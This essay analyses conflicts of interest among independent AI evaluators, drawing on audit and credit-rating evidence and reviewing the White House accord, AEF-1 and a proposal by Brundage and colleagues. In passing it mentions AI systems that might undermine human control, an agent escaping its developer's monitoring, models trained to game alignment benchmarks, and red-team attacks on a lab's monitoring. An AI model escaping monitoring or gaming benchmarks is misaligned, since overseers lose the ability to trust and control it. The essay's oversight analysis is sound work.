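| Auditors | Lawsuits, reputation and the right to practice | Corrected accounts and indirect signs | Mixed, and small on average |

The evidence is clearest for rating agencies and emissions stations, where results are easiest to measure. Lenient stations also faced a fairly low risk of punishment. In 2010 New York audited every station at least once, but revoked or suspended only 175 licenses, equal to about 1.5% of the number of stations in the study.

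Researchers can detect a small bias in ratings only across thousands of cases. A company whose rating is 0.3 notches too high will usually repay its debts anyway, so nobody can point to that rating as a mistake. The agency therefore risks little by being slightly generous, even though Baghai and Becker can detect the pattern afterwards. Researchers could easily miss a similar bias among auditors, whose mistakes are harder to measure, so the stronger evidence against rating agencies doesn't prove that consulting affects them more than it affects auditors.

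This explanation only partly fits pay consultants. Nobody can verify the right salary for a chief executive, which may be why studies of cross-selling disagree. But the 10% difference appeared at companies that had switched to consultants that sold no other services. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also filed false reports, though they had no consulting contracts. A checker that faces little penalty for mistakes may favor whoever can replace it even if it sells only one service, and selling others gives it more business to lose.

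Rating agencies have sometimes paid heavily for their mistakes. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle a US government lawsuit alleging that its business relationships with investment banks had influenced its ratings of complex securities. But those ratings dated from before the 2008 financial crisis, and a penalty years later will not deter an agency that doesn't expect it.

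## How far the evidence applies to AI evaluators

Selling other services to clients seems to do the clearest harm among inspectors who lose little by being lenient, such as credit rating agencies and garages that test emissions. AI evaluators are probably closer to these inspectors than to the auditors of listed companies, whom investors can sue and regulators inspect. But some differences between AI evaluation and auditing make the conflict of interest milder, and others make it milder in some ways and worse in others.

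### Audit firms and AI evaluators compared

| Feature | Audit firms | AI evaluators | Conflict compared with accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible clients | Thousands of listed companies | Perhaps eight or ten developers | Worse |
| Advisory share of income | About half at the largest US firms in 1999 | Nothing from developers at METR; undisclosed elsewhere | Unknown |
| Legal liability | Investors can sue | Probably very little | Worse |
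| Duty to be audited | Listed companies have one | Mostly voluntary | Worse for dependence, milder for leniency |
| Agreed standards | Detailed | Few | Worse |
| Later events that expose a bad report | Corrected accounts and bankruptcies | Retests of released models, but few events that test a judgment about catastrophe | Worse for the most important judgments |
| Value of inside knowledge | Considerable | Very high | Same conflict, but more to gain from combining the work |

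METR's *Updates* mentions eight companies that had published frontier safety policies by February 2025. An evaluator with eight equal clients would get 12.5% of its income from each, whereas Andersen got about 0.5% of its income from Enron. With six equal clients, each would supply about 16.7%, which is above the 15% share at which EU rules require an audit firm to discuss safeguards with the client's audit committee. Selling to governments or banks as well would make the evaluator less dependent on each developer.

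Evaluators that sell advice don't publish what share of their revenue comes from it, so it is hard to tell whether that share makes conflicts of interest better or worse. The market for evaluating eight developers is small, so a company with investors to satisfy will probably want to sell those developers other services too.

Auditors and AI evaluators differ more clearly in their legal liability. An investor who loses money on false accounts can argue that the auditor's opinion misled them. Somebody harmed by an AI model has probably never read an evaluation of it, and would find it much harder to blame the evaluator in court. American auditors had lawsuits to fear, so the reassuring studies of their fees are a poor guide to what evaluators would do.

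Developers have more power over evaluators because they have no duty to be audited. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another, and investors will ask why, whereas a developer can often stop inviting outsiders. Anthropic and other companies have pledged, in an accord with the White House, to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they could abandon that pledge more easily than a legal duty.

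However, requiring evaluations also creates customers who only want to pass. The factories in Gujarat had to file pollution reports, and many bought the cheapest ones they could get. A developer that volunteers for an evaluation presumably wants to learn something or to be believed. A lenient evaluator is little use for learning, and helps the developer to be believed only as long as readers don't notice the leniency. As evaluation becomes compulsory, evaluators may depend less on any one developer's goodwill, but they will also meet more developers who would rather not know what an evaluation could find.

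Standards matter because self-interest affects people's judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. The companies' safety claims are also too imprecise for an evaluator to cleanly confirm or refute. Auditors who object to a client's accounts can often point to a rule, but evaluators have to rely on their own judgment, which is harder to defend against a client and easier to bend without noticing.

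Brundage and colleagues add that developers negotiate separate contracts with evaluators, rarely publish the terms, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator may therefore be able to please a developer by agreeing to leave out awkward questions, without getting any answer wrong.

A bad judgment about catastrophic risk would also take a long time to discover. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100. There is still a 99% chance that nothing happens and the evaluator looks right. Credit ratings have the same problem, but Baghai and Becker could check ratings against defaults across thousands of companies. AI models also change so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If a report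 proves wrong, the evaluator could say that it described an earlier version of the model.

Claims about what a model can do are easier to check. If an evaluator reports that a model can't carry out a certain cyberattack, anyone with access to the released model can test the claim. Incidents are another test, since an AI agent that escapes its developer's monitoring will embarrass whoever approved the monitoring.

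The best argument for letting an evaluator also advise developers is that advising gives it inside knowledge. Outsiders know very little about how developers train and monitor their models, so an adviser's knowledge of a lab's systems could be more useful than an accountant's knowledge of a client's inventory. But an evaluator can get much of this knowledge without selling services. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The benefit of advisory work is therefore limited to what an evaluator couldn't learn through such access.

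Most of the things that restrain auditors are weaker for AI evaluators, so the bias is probably larger for evaluators than the small average effects in the fee studies suggest. One difference in evaluators' favor is that many took the job because they fear what AI could do, but the research on unconscious bias gives little reason to think this would keep a large contract from biasing them.

### No study measures the effect of advisory fees

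The direct evidence on AI evaluators is mostly their own accounts of particular projects. The two best examples come from METR's work, which was unpaid in both cases.

In its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies had affected the process. A company that disliked where the study was heading could withdraw without readers finding out. METR also did not attribute some findings to particular companies. In notes on outside risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, classifies the report as one that deliberately makes it very hard to compare companies. Making comparison hard probably persuaded companies to share more, but it also protected the worst of them from criticism.

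METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report points the other way. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They made these criticisms even though Anthropic had the right to veto the review. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report.

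The review shows that an evaluator can criticize a developer even when it depends on that developer's permission. It doesn't show that being unpaid is what allowed METR to criticize Anthropic, since nobody knows what a paid evaluator would have written about the same report. A paid evaluator might have been critical too, as auditors are when they give paying clients going-concern opinions. The *Frontier Risk Report* also doesn't show that refusing fees is pointless, because a paid evaluator might have made larger concessions. To learn what effect advisory fees have, researchers need to compare evaluators that receive them with evaluators that don't, and no study has yet done this.

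Baghai and Becker compared ratings of the same company by agencies that did and didn't sell it other services. A similar comparison of AI evaluators would be difficult. Several evaluators now examine the same developers, but they rarely answer the same question, and there are too few developers to detect a small bias.

An experiment is more feasible. Researchers could give evaluators an invented risk report and vary whether they are told the developer or somebody else is paying them. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's similar experiment with auditors, which side participants worked for shifted their judgments by slightly more than a third of a standard deviation. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 250 evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. METR has about 35 employees, so the researchers would have to recruit from most of the field or use people with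 less experience.

### Access can create a conflict without any payment

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has much the same conflict of interest as one that depends on it for fees. The earlier calculation of when an evaluator gains by keeping quiet also applies to a nonprofit, with the value of continued access in place of future profit from the client. Access makes research possible, attracts donors and staff, and gives the nonprofit a chance to catch a more serious problem later. Wanting that chance is a good motive, but it could still lead an evaluator to keep quiet about a smaller problem today.

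METR lists 15 reports on the capabilities of particular models or groups of models. Twelve involved a partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, were done without the companies' involvement because anyone can download and test those models. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped cooperating, METR could still test their public products, but it would lose most of what makes its evaluations unusual.

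Gyges argues that METR has no real authority over Anthropic because Anthropic can remove it at any time. The same is true of any voluntary arrangement. Gyges also regards METR's free tokens as financial dependence, which would give METR something to lose besides its access.

Some organizations are less exposed to this conflict of interest than others. When a commenter compared evaluators' position with Andersen's at Enron, Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning but said that Redwood depended little on official relationships with developers. He said losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

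Access may be harder to replace than money. An evaluator that loses a fee can look for another client or a donor, but only OpenAI can let it examine OpenAI's unreleased models. But an evaluator that hides its findings to keep its access loses much of the reason for wanting access, whereas a fee is just as useful to a company that publishes nothing. Access should therefore tempt evaluators to soften or delay their findings more than to hide them.

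The terms of access can reduce the problem. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that under the arrangement announced in October, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on them.

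Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, but readers can't check it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the kind of question where wanting to stay on good terms with Anthropic could affect that judgment.

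Advisory work would strengthen this dependence. A developer unhappy with an evaluator that also sold it monitoring software could both withdraw the evaluator's access and cancel the software contract.

### Producing facts and judging evidence

Shlegeris distinguishes between generating facts and analyzing evidence. Evaluators generate facts when they test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or try to break through a lab's monitoring. They analyze evidence, most of it produced by others, when they review a developer's risk report. Some projects, including the *Frontier Risk Report*, involve both.

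Analysis is probably more vulnerable to unconscious bias, because a reviewer usually has no test to settle whether an argument is good enough. The reviewer also judges the developer's overall case for safety, so a slightly generous reading can change the conclusion that people quote.

People who generate facts have more opportunity to be lazy. An attacker who gives up after two days may report that a safeguard held, and readers can't easily tell whether the safeguard was strong or the attacker didn't try hard enough. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. If the employee had found only one, nobody outside would have known that there were others.

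A second team can repeat a factual test only if it knows the first team's methods. Shlegeris points out that evaluators sometimes keep their methods private, and that this happens only with factual work. For example, publishing a dangerous-capability test could let developers train their models to pass it. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly because this makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. But even METR's investigation of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which Cotra considers fairly transparent, described its methods without releasing its prompts or code.

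It would therefore make sense to set the strictest limits on advisory work by the people who judge the overall case. Little may be lost by this. Shlegeris suspects that testing a lab's computer security and assessing its overall risk need quite different skills, and he sees no particular benefit in having one organization do both. He was not discussing fees, but if he is right, one organization could keep attacking safeguards and advising on how to fix them while another decided whether the developer's models were safe enough.

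### Which advisory services are riskiest

No study ranks the services that an AI evaluator might sell. The order below, from most to least risky, is based on how directly the evaluator would judge its own work, how easily someone else could check the result, and how much money is likely to be involved.

1. Drafting a safety argument and then reviewing it. The evaluator would be judging its own reasoning, and there is no instrument to correct it. It would also have spent weeks looking for reasons to believe that the model was safe, much like the agents in the experiments who couldn't become neutral after taking a client's side.
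2. Designing a safeguard and then testing it. This is equally clear self-review, but a safeguard can fail in ways that are hard to explain away, and another team can attack it. The designers' main weakness is that they may not think to test for the problems they overlooked when they built it.
3. Selling monitoring software. An evaluator that found a developer's monitoring inadequate would be criticizing its own product, and might lose payments that would otherwise continue for years. The risk is lower if its evaluations have nothing to do with monitoring, though the income could still influence it.
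4. Selling training data. The contracts may be very large, which makes this mostly a problem of economic dependence. It also becomes self-review if the evaluator tests the skill or behavior that its data was meant to teach.
5. Joint research. Researchers who publish together usually let others examine their methods, and there may be little or no payment. But they also become friends and share the credit, so they shouldn't be the only people to evaluate a technique that they helped to develop.
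6. General policy advice. Advice that an evaluator publishes for every developer creates little dependence on any of them. Private advice is riskier, especially if the evaluator later reviews whether the resulting policy is adequate.

METR does the last kind of work without charging developers. It planned to keep advising companies on their safety policies in 2026 (METR, 2025), and it also publishes comparisons of the policies companies have adopted. This involves some self-review, but it would be hard to find anyone who understood these policies well and had never offered an opinion on what they should contain.

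The accounting evidence supports only part of this ranking. Tax work has a good record, which is a reason to worry less about services whose results an outsider can test. But the fee studies found no clear harm from information systems work, an obvious case of self-review, so the support for ranking self-review first comes more from the theory and the experiments.

The amount of money can also change which services raise the most concern. A training-data contract that supplied half of an evaluator's income would be more worrying than a few days of paid work on a safeguard.

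### Would a ban use up the experts?

The most serious objection to separating advice from evaluation is that very few people can do either. METR lists two dozen technical staff on its website. Six METR employees are working inside Anthropic, and placing six at each of the five companies with which METR has piloted risk assessments would take 30 people, nearly its whole staff. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the field's most urgent tasks is to increase the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality. A rule that made experts choose between advising and evaluating would seem to reduce that number.

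The harm a ban would do depends on what it covers. Barring evaluators from selling advice to anyone would probably drive some organizations out of evaluation, since advice and products may well pay better. The bans in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were narrower and covered only sales to a firm's own audit clients.

For example, suppose there are four developers and four evaluators. Two evaluators could advise the first two developers and evaluate the other two, while the remaining evaluators do the reverse. All four evaluators would still do both kinds of work, and each developer would have two possible advisers and two possible evaluators. The rule would halve each developer's choice of evaluators without removing any experts from the field.

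Real specialists aren't so interchangeable. If only one team can properly test whether a model would help make a biological weapon, and that team has already advised the developer on its safeguards, a ban could leave the developer with a worse evaluation or none. Developers also compete, so they may not want an evaluator that has just advised a rival to examine their most secret work, and they might suspect it of being too harsh.

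Advisory work also takes time away from evaluation, since someone who spends six months building a lab's monitors isn't evaluating anybody during that time. Audit offices that sold a lot of other services seem to have done worse audits. But product revenue can pay for more staff, and helping to fix a dangerous flaw may be a better use of an expert's time than writing a report about it. A rule that only stops evaluators from selling to the developers they evaluate would preserve most of these benefits, because a company that makes monitoring software could still sell it to banks and other developers. The company couldn't learn from its product's use at the labs whose models it tests, though, which could be a real loss if those labs have the most advanced AI agents.

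Larger firms such as Accenture could ease the shortage, though most of their staff have presumably never tested frontier models. These firms also sell many other services, so relying on them would make the conflict of interest harder to avoid.

The experience of accounting is only partly reassuring. Audit firms lost much of their consulting income from audit clients after 2002 and kept auditing, but listed companies had to keep buying audits, and paid more for them. An AI evaluator that gave up its advisory contracts would have no such guaranteed market. The objection is therefore strongest while evaluation remains voluntary, and would be much weaker if developers had to pay for independent evaluations regardless of the results.

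## Independence rules for AI evaluators today

Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but their agreement doesn't define independence, so an auditor could apparently keep selling advice or software to a company while auditing it. Stricter rules exist, but they either cover a different kind of work or are still recommendations.

### The White House accord

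On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose place SpaceX took in later talks. The text takes up about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

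1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

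An auditor who read the third point literally would check only whether the controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. METR considered whether they were good enough in its October review of Anthropic's risk report, but an auditor could comply with the accord without doing so.

The board committee resembles the audit committees that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened, but under that law the committee also hires and pays the auditor. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), the company finds its own external auditor and the committee oversees the work, so managers could choose the auditor.

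The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The promises apply to developers, not evaluators, and for now they cover only those six companies, which leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

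The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to set up an internal team by the end of the year and hire an outside auditor to "monitor model safety". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

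In this order, a company could hire its auditor a month before the committee meets to review compliance, and before it has settled the standards the auditor will check. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline.

The phrase "monitor model safety" could also create a conflict of interest, because an auditor that monitored a company's models day to day would be one of the company's controls and would have to judge its own work. Stan's list of deadlines assigns monitoring only to the internal team, which would avoid this problem.

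Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he should know the accounting precedent well.

### Complaints from firms that sell assurance

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' computer security. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord calls for independent assessments without specifying who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

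In one of Desai's examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favorable report. If the same firm helped design the controls, readers have reason to doubt its objectivity. If the evaluation left out major risks, customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, document how they manage conflicts, and submit to independent quality reviews. These measures would reveal advisory work for the same developer but not ban it.

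Patrick Sullivan, a vice president at A-LIGN, made a similar complaint three days later in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible audit market protects the public and protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. The cheap pollution reports in Gujarat are an example of such undercutting.

Both executives have a commercial interest in the rules they want. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and A-LIGN sells audits against security and AI standards. If the White House required accreditation, both firms would probably gain customers, while small research groups might have to spend time and money qualifying. That is a reason to be skeptical of an accreditation requirement, but the executives' complaint seems right.

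Desai accepts that assurance firms lack some of the necessary skills. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and records. Desai points to a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Desai also notes that better methods alone would not make the assessors independent.

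### Certifiers already face a ban

Accredited certifiers may not consult for companies they certify, and the accord has no rule of this kind. The ban applies under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for organizations that certify management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for handling something such as quality or security. It also applies under ISO/IEC 42006, which covers certifiers of AI management systems.

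A firm cannot consult for a developer while certifying its AI management system, but most testing of frontier models falls outside this ban because it doesn't lead to such a certificate. METR, for example, measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol without certifying OpenAI's procedures. A certifier could confirm that a developer has a sensible procedure for testing its models without running any of the tests. A firm that only tests a developer's models may therefore be free to consult for that developer.

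The auditors that the six companies are about to hire will check controls, which is closer to certification than most model testing is. A company could hire an accredited certifier, and the ban on consulting would apply if the job included a formal certificate. But the accord doesn't require this.

### AEF-1 and other voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that evaluate AI, has written a standard called AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay must not depend on its results, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It should also be free to choose its own methods, rather than being limited to checking the developer's preferred tests. The Forum recommends these terms as a baseline for contracts, and they apply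 only where evaluators and developers adopt them.

Apollo Research's policy also bars pay that depends on an evaluation's result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but Brundage and colleagues caution that an evaluator may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a good report. The rule would also still allow a developer to pay the same evaluator fixed prices for an evaluation and for monitoring software, because neither payment would depend on the result.

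The disclosure rule could achieve more if evaluators gave enough detail. If they published what share of their income came from each developer, and how much of that income was for evaluation, readers could judge their financial dependence.

Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to avoid relying on one client and to keep assurance separate from consulting. They write that independence requirements like these feature prominently in AEF-1, but the specific terms they cite from it concern pay, disclosure and methods. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 might therefore still sell other services to the developer.

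The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, has published a report on how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". The report lists methodological independence as one benefit. Methodological independence differs from financial independence, because an evaluator can use its own methods and still rely on the developer for most of its income.

### Governments have left most of this open

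Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress has not passed any of the proposed bills on frontier AI. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap. State legislatures have been more active, but Duball reports that they have concentrated on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Liability could also restrain evaluators, as it may restrain financial auditors.

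Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept terms on the use of independent outside evaluators. Because the signatories are developers, the Code affects evaluators mainly through the contracts developers are willing to offer them.

Governments have also given advice through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Because the document is only guidance, it cannot stop an evaluator from selling a developer other services.

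### The proposal by Brundage and colleagues

The most detailed proposal came out in January 2026, eight months before the accord. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine frontier developers as whole organizations, including their computer security and how they make safety decisions. The auditors could be nonprofits or companies, and might include law and accounting firms. Some of the contributors worked at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so the proposal would restrict some contributors' employers while creating more demand for those employers' work.

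The proposal calls for "strict boundaries between assurance work and non-assurance work", such as consulting. It also recommends restricting non-audit services, as in accounting, but does not list banned services the way the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does. A strict boundary could mean that an evaluator sells nothing else to a developer it audits, or only that separate teams do the two jobs. Indian rating agencies sold consulting through separate subsidiaries and still gave their consulting clients higher ratings.

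The second limit is on income. An auditor should avoid "material revenue dependence on any single client", meaning it shouldn't earn so much from one client that people could reasonably doubt its independence. Other fields often cap this at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would struggle to stay within either cap, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher one.

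They add that an evaluator could stay below the threshold more easily if it also had other business. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, including $2 million (20%) from one developer. If it then sells $4 million of monitoring software to banks, the developer's share falls to about 14%, although the developer still pays $2 million. The evaluator as a whole has become less dependent on the developer, but the staff who work for that developer may not have. A limit on the share of income from one developer could therefore encourage evaluators to sell more products to other customers.

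Owning shares in developers is a bigger problem in AI than in most fields because many of the experts used to work at a lab and were partly paid in stock. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Under the proposal, the lead auditor may not directly own shares in the developer, but other team members may own some if they disclose it. The proposal doesn't settle how to treat shares held indirectly, such as through an index fund.

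The proposal also includes public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The similar rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers only moves from the audit firm to senior jobs at the client. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but not lead the audit.

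Brundage and colleagues recognize that a lead auditor might then be a front for the subcontractor who did the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which would give them a personal reason to check the subcontractor's work. They would allow other exceptions while experts are scarce, provided the auditor explains and prominently discloses them.

Even with all of this, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they wanted to see progress toward other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Under the accord, the six companies have until the same date to hire their own auditors.

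In the meantime, standard contracts could make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor by giving every auditor the same minimum access and the same right to report. A developer could correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions, but the auditor would keep a record of the objections. Either side could take unresolved disputes to arbitration. These terms would be stricter than the arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI a veto over some of METR's conclusions.

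To oversee the auditors, the proposal calls for an accreditation program and a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with standards that the government would approve. The nonprofit could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. Governments could also increase demand for auditing by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy.

The table compares these rules and proposals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which applies to auditors of companies listed in the United States. A dash means the question is open.

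| Rule | Disclosure | Banned services | Fee limits | Who appoints | Who inspects the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | No rule on conflicts | None defined | – | The developer | Nobody named; a board committee receives the auditor's reports |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Potential conflicts, including financial dependence | – | Pay may not depend on results | – | – |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 (accredited certifiers) | – | Consulting for companies they certify | – | – | Accreditation bodies |
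| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Public registers of conflicts and financial ties | Restrictions recommended, but no list | No material dependence on one client; threshold undecided | The developer for now, under standard terms | A new body modeled on the PCAOB |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (law) | Approved non-audit services | Bookkeeping, systems design, valuations and others | No cap | The board's audit committee | The PCAOB |

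## Safeguards the evidence supports

The six companies that signed the White House accord are about to hire auditors under contracts that they can largely write. They could put independence rules into those contracts without waiting for Congress. Nobody has measured how any of the safeguards below affects AI evaluators, and the evidence from other fields is uneven. That evidence is strongest for having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator while a third party repeats some of the evaluator's tests. Rules aimed directly at advisory services rest more on theory and small experiments.

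### A ban on evaluating one's own designs

An evaluator should not evaluate safeguards, training data or safety arguments that it worked on, or review risk reports that rely heavily on them. It should keep a public list of this work for each developer. The ban should cover unpaid work too, because people can be attached to a design even if no one paid them for it.

That attachment doesn't end with the contract, so the ban needs a waiting period. Congress chose one year for a similar problem, auditors who take senior finance jobs at a client, but no study shows how long is enough. A wait of one year or until the developer replaces the safeguard, whichever is later, seems reasonable.

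The evidence for this rule is moderate. The experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents support it, but the studies of auditors who designed their clients' information systems do not, and those studies are the closest thing accounting has to a direct test.

The rule also needs to define "design" carefully. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, saying that she helps clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time", because the field has so few standards. A ban on designing the test as well as the safeguard would stop much of this work. The ban should therefore cover only the design of what is being tested, even though this leaves the client some influence over what counts as passing. Evaluators should also be free to recommend fixes in their reports, as long as they don't build them.

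Designers who are barred from evaluating their own safeguard can still hand over their documents and answer the new evaluator's questions without scoring anything. This partly answers the usual objection that bans waste knowledge, which matters here because the designers know the safeguard best. Some knowledge would still be lost, since designers may not volunteer a weakness that embarrasses them.

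A developer could also abuse the rule by hiring its harshest evaluator for a small design job in order to disqualify it. The evaluator could refuse, but might not if it is short of money.

### Approval by the developer's board

A developer's safety staff are the people there most likely to buy an evaluator's advice, and the evaluator judges their work. They could reward a friendly evaluator with a contract, perhaps without meaning to. The independent board committees that the accord calls for could approve such contracts in advance, as audit committees do in American accounting. Before the company bought anything else from its evaluator, the committee would review the price and purpose, ask whether another supplier could do the job, and record its reasons.

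The evidence on these safeguards is mostly about whether auditors appear independent. In an experiment in *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence*, non-professional investors thought auditors were more independent when the company had a strong audit committee, and they expected managers to accept more of a correction the auditors wanted. Changing the whole audit firm every five years, instead of only the partner in charge, made no significant difference to their beliefs.

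Requiring a committee's approval takes little effort, but the committee can approve every request. Directors also answer to shareholders, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. The committee is a useful check on the safety team, but for these reasons it can't replace a ban.

### Publishing the fees

Once a year, each evaluator would publish a table of what it received from each developer for evaluation, advice, products, data and research. It would list free computing at the public price, or at the price of the developer's most similar public model if it used an unreleased one. It should also list contracts it has signed but not yet started, because American companies showed more signs of manipulated earnings just before they bought more consulting from their auditors.

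Disclosure backfired in some of the experiments with advisers, which is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone but a weaker reason to keep the fees secret. The listeners in those experiments had to decide what to do with one piece of advice. Published fees would let boards choose a different evaluator and researchers compare many evaluations, as they have done with audits since 2001.

Publishing fees may reduce trust in honest evaluators' work, since Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect a loss of impartiality in "a pay-for-play business". Competitors would also learn each other's prices, though evaluators could publish ranges instead of exact amounts. The easiest way to evade the rule is to label advice as evaluation, so somebody has to define the categories and an outside accountant should check the table.

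### A limit on income from one developer

Common limits in other professions include capping the income from any one client at 15% or 10% of the total. An evaluator with clients of equal size would need at least seven to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. If only six developers buy evaluations, an evaluator that served all six would still break both limits unless it had other income. The table shows how much other income it would need.

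| What the six developers pay | Largest developer's share | Other income needed for a 15% limit | Other income needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million each | 16.7% | $0.7 million | $4 million |
| One pays $2 million, five pay $1 million | 28.6% | $6.3 million | $13 million |
| One pays $5 million, five pay $1 million | 50% | $23.3 million | $40 million |

An evaluator with six developers paying equal fees could feasibly meet a 15% limit on the share of its income from any one client. But if one developer pays twice as much as each of the others, the evaluator needs almost as much money from elsewhere as it earns from all six together. A new evaluator with a single client could not meet the limit.

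No study shows that 15% is safer than 25%, but there is better evidence that limits change what companies buy. *Study on the Audit Directive* found that 234 companies were over the EU's 70% cap on non-audit services in 2015, and that more than half of them were under it by 2018. Investors seem to have liked the idea too. *European Market Reaction to Audit Reforms* estimates that news of the EU proposals raised share values by about €109 billion in total, and attributes the gain to the cap and the ban on some services. The estimate is rough because share prices move for many reasons, and it measures investors' expectations rather than the effect on audits.

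For now, 15% would work better as a warning level than as a limit. An evaluator above it would have to disclose this in its reports and have another evaluator review its conclusions. A hard limit of one third, with an exemption for an evaluator's first two years, might be realistic for evaluators with several clients. But any such number is a guess, and evaluators could get around the limit by selling unrelated products.

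### Separate teams or separate companies

In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, asked the four largest accounting firms to separate their audit practices from the rest of their business. FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) confirmed that they had done so. The Centre for Public Interest Audit's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026) describes the rules. Each audit practice has its own accounts and a board with a majority of independent members. It pays a market price for specialists from other parts of the firm, and at least 75% of its revenue must come from audit work. Under FRC's *Operational separation of audit practices*, audit partners get no reward for sales they pass to colleagues.

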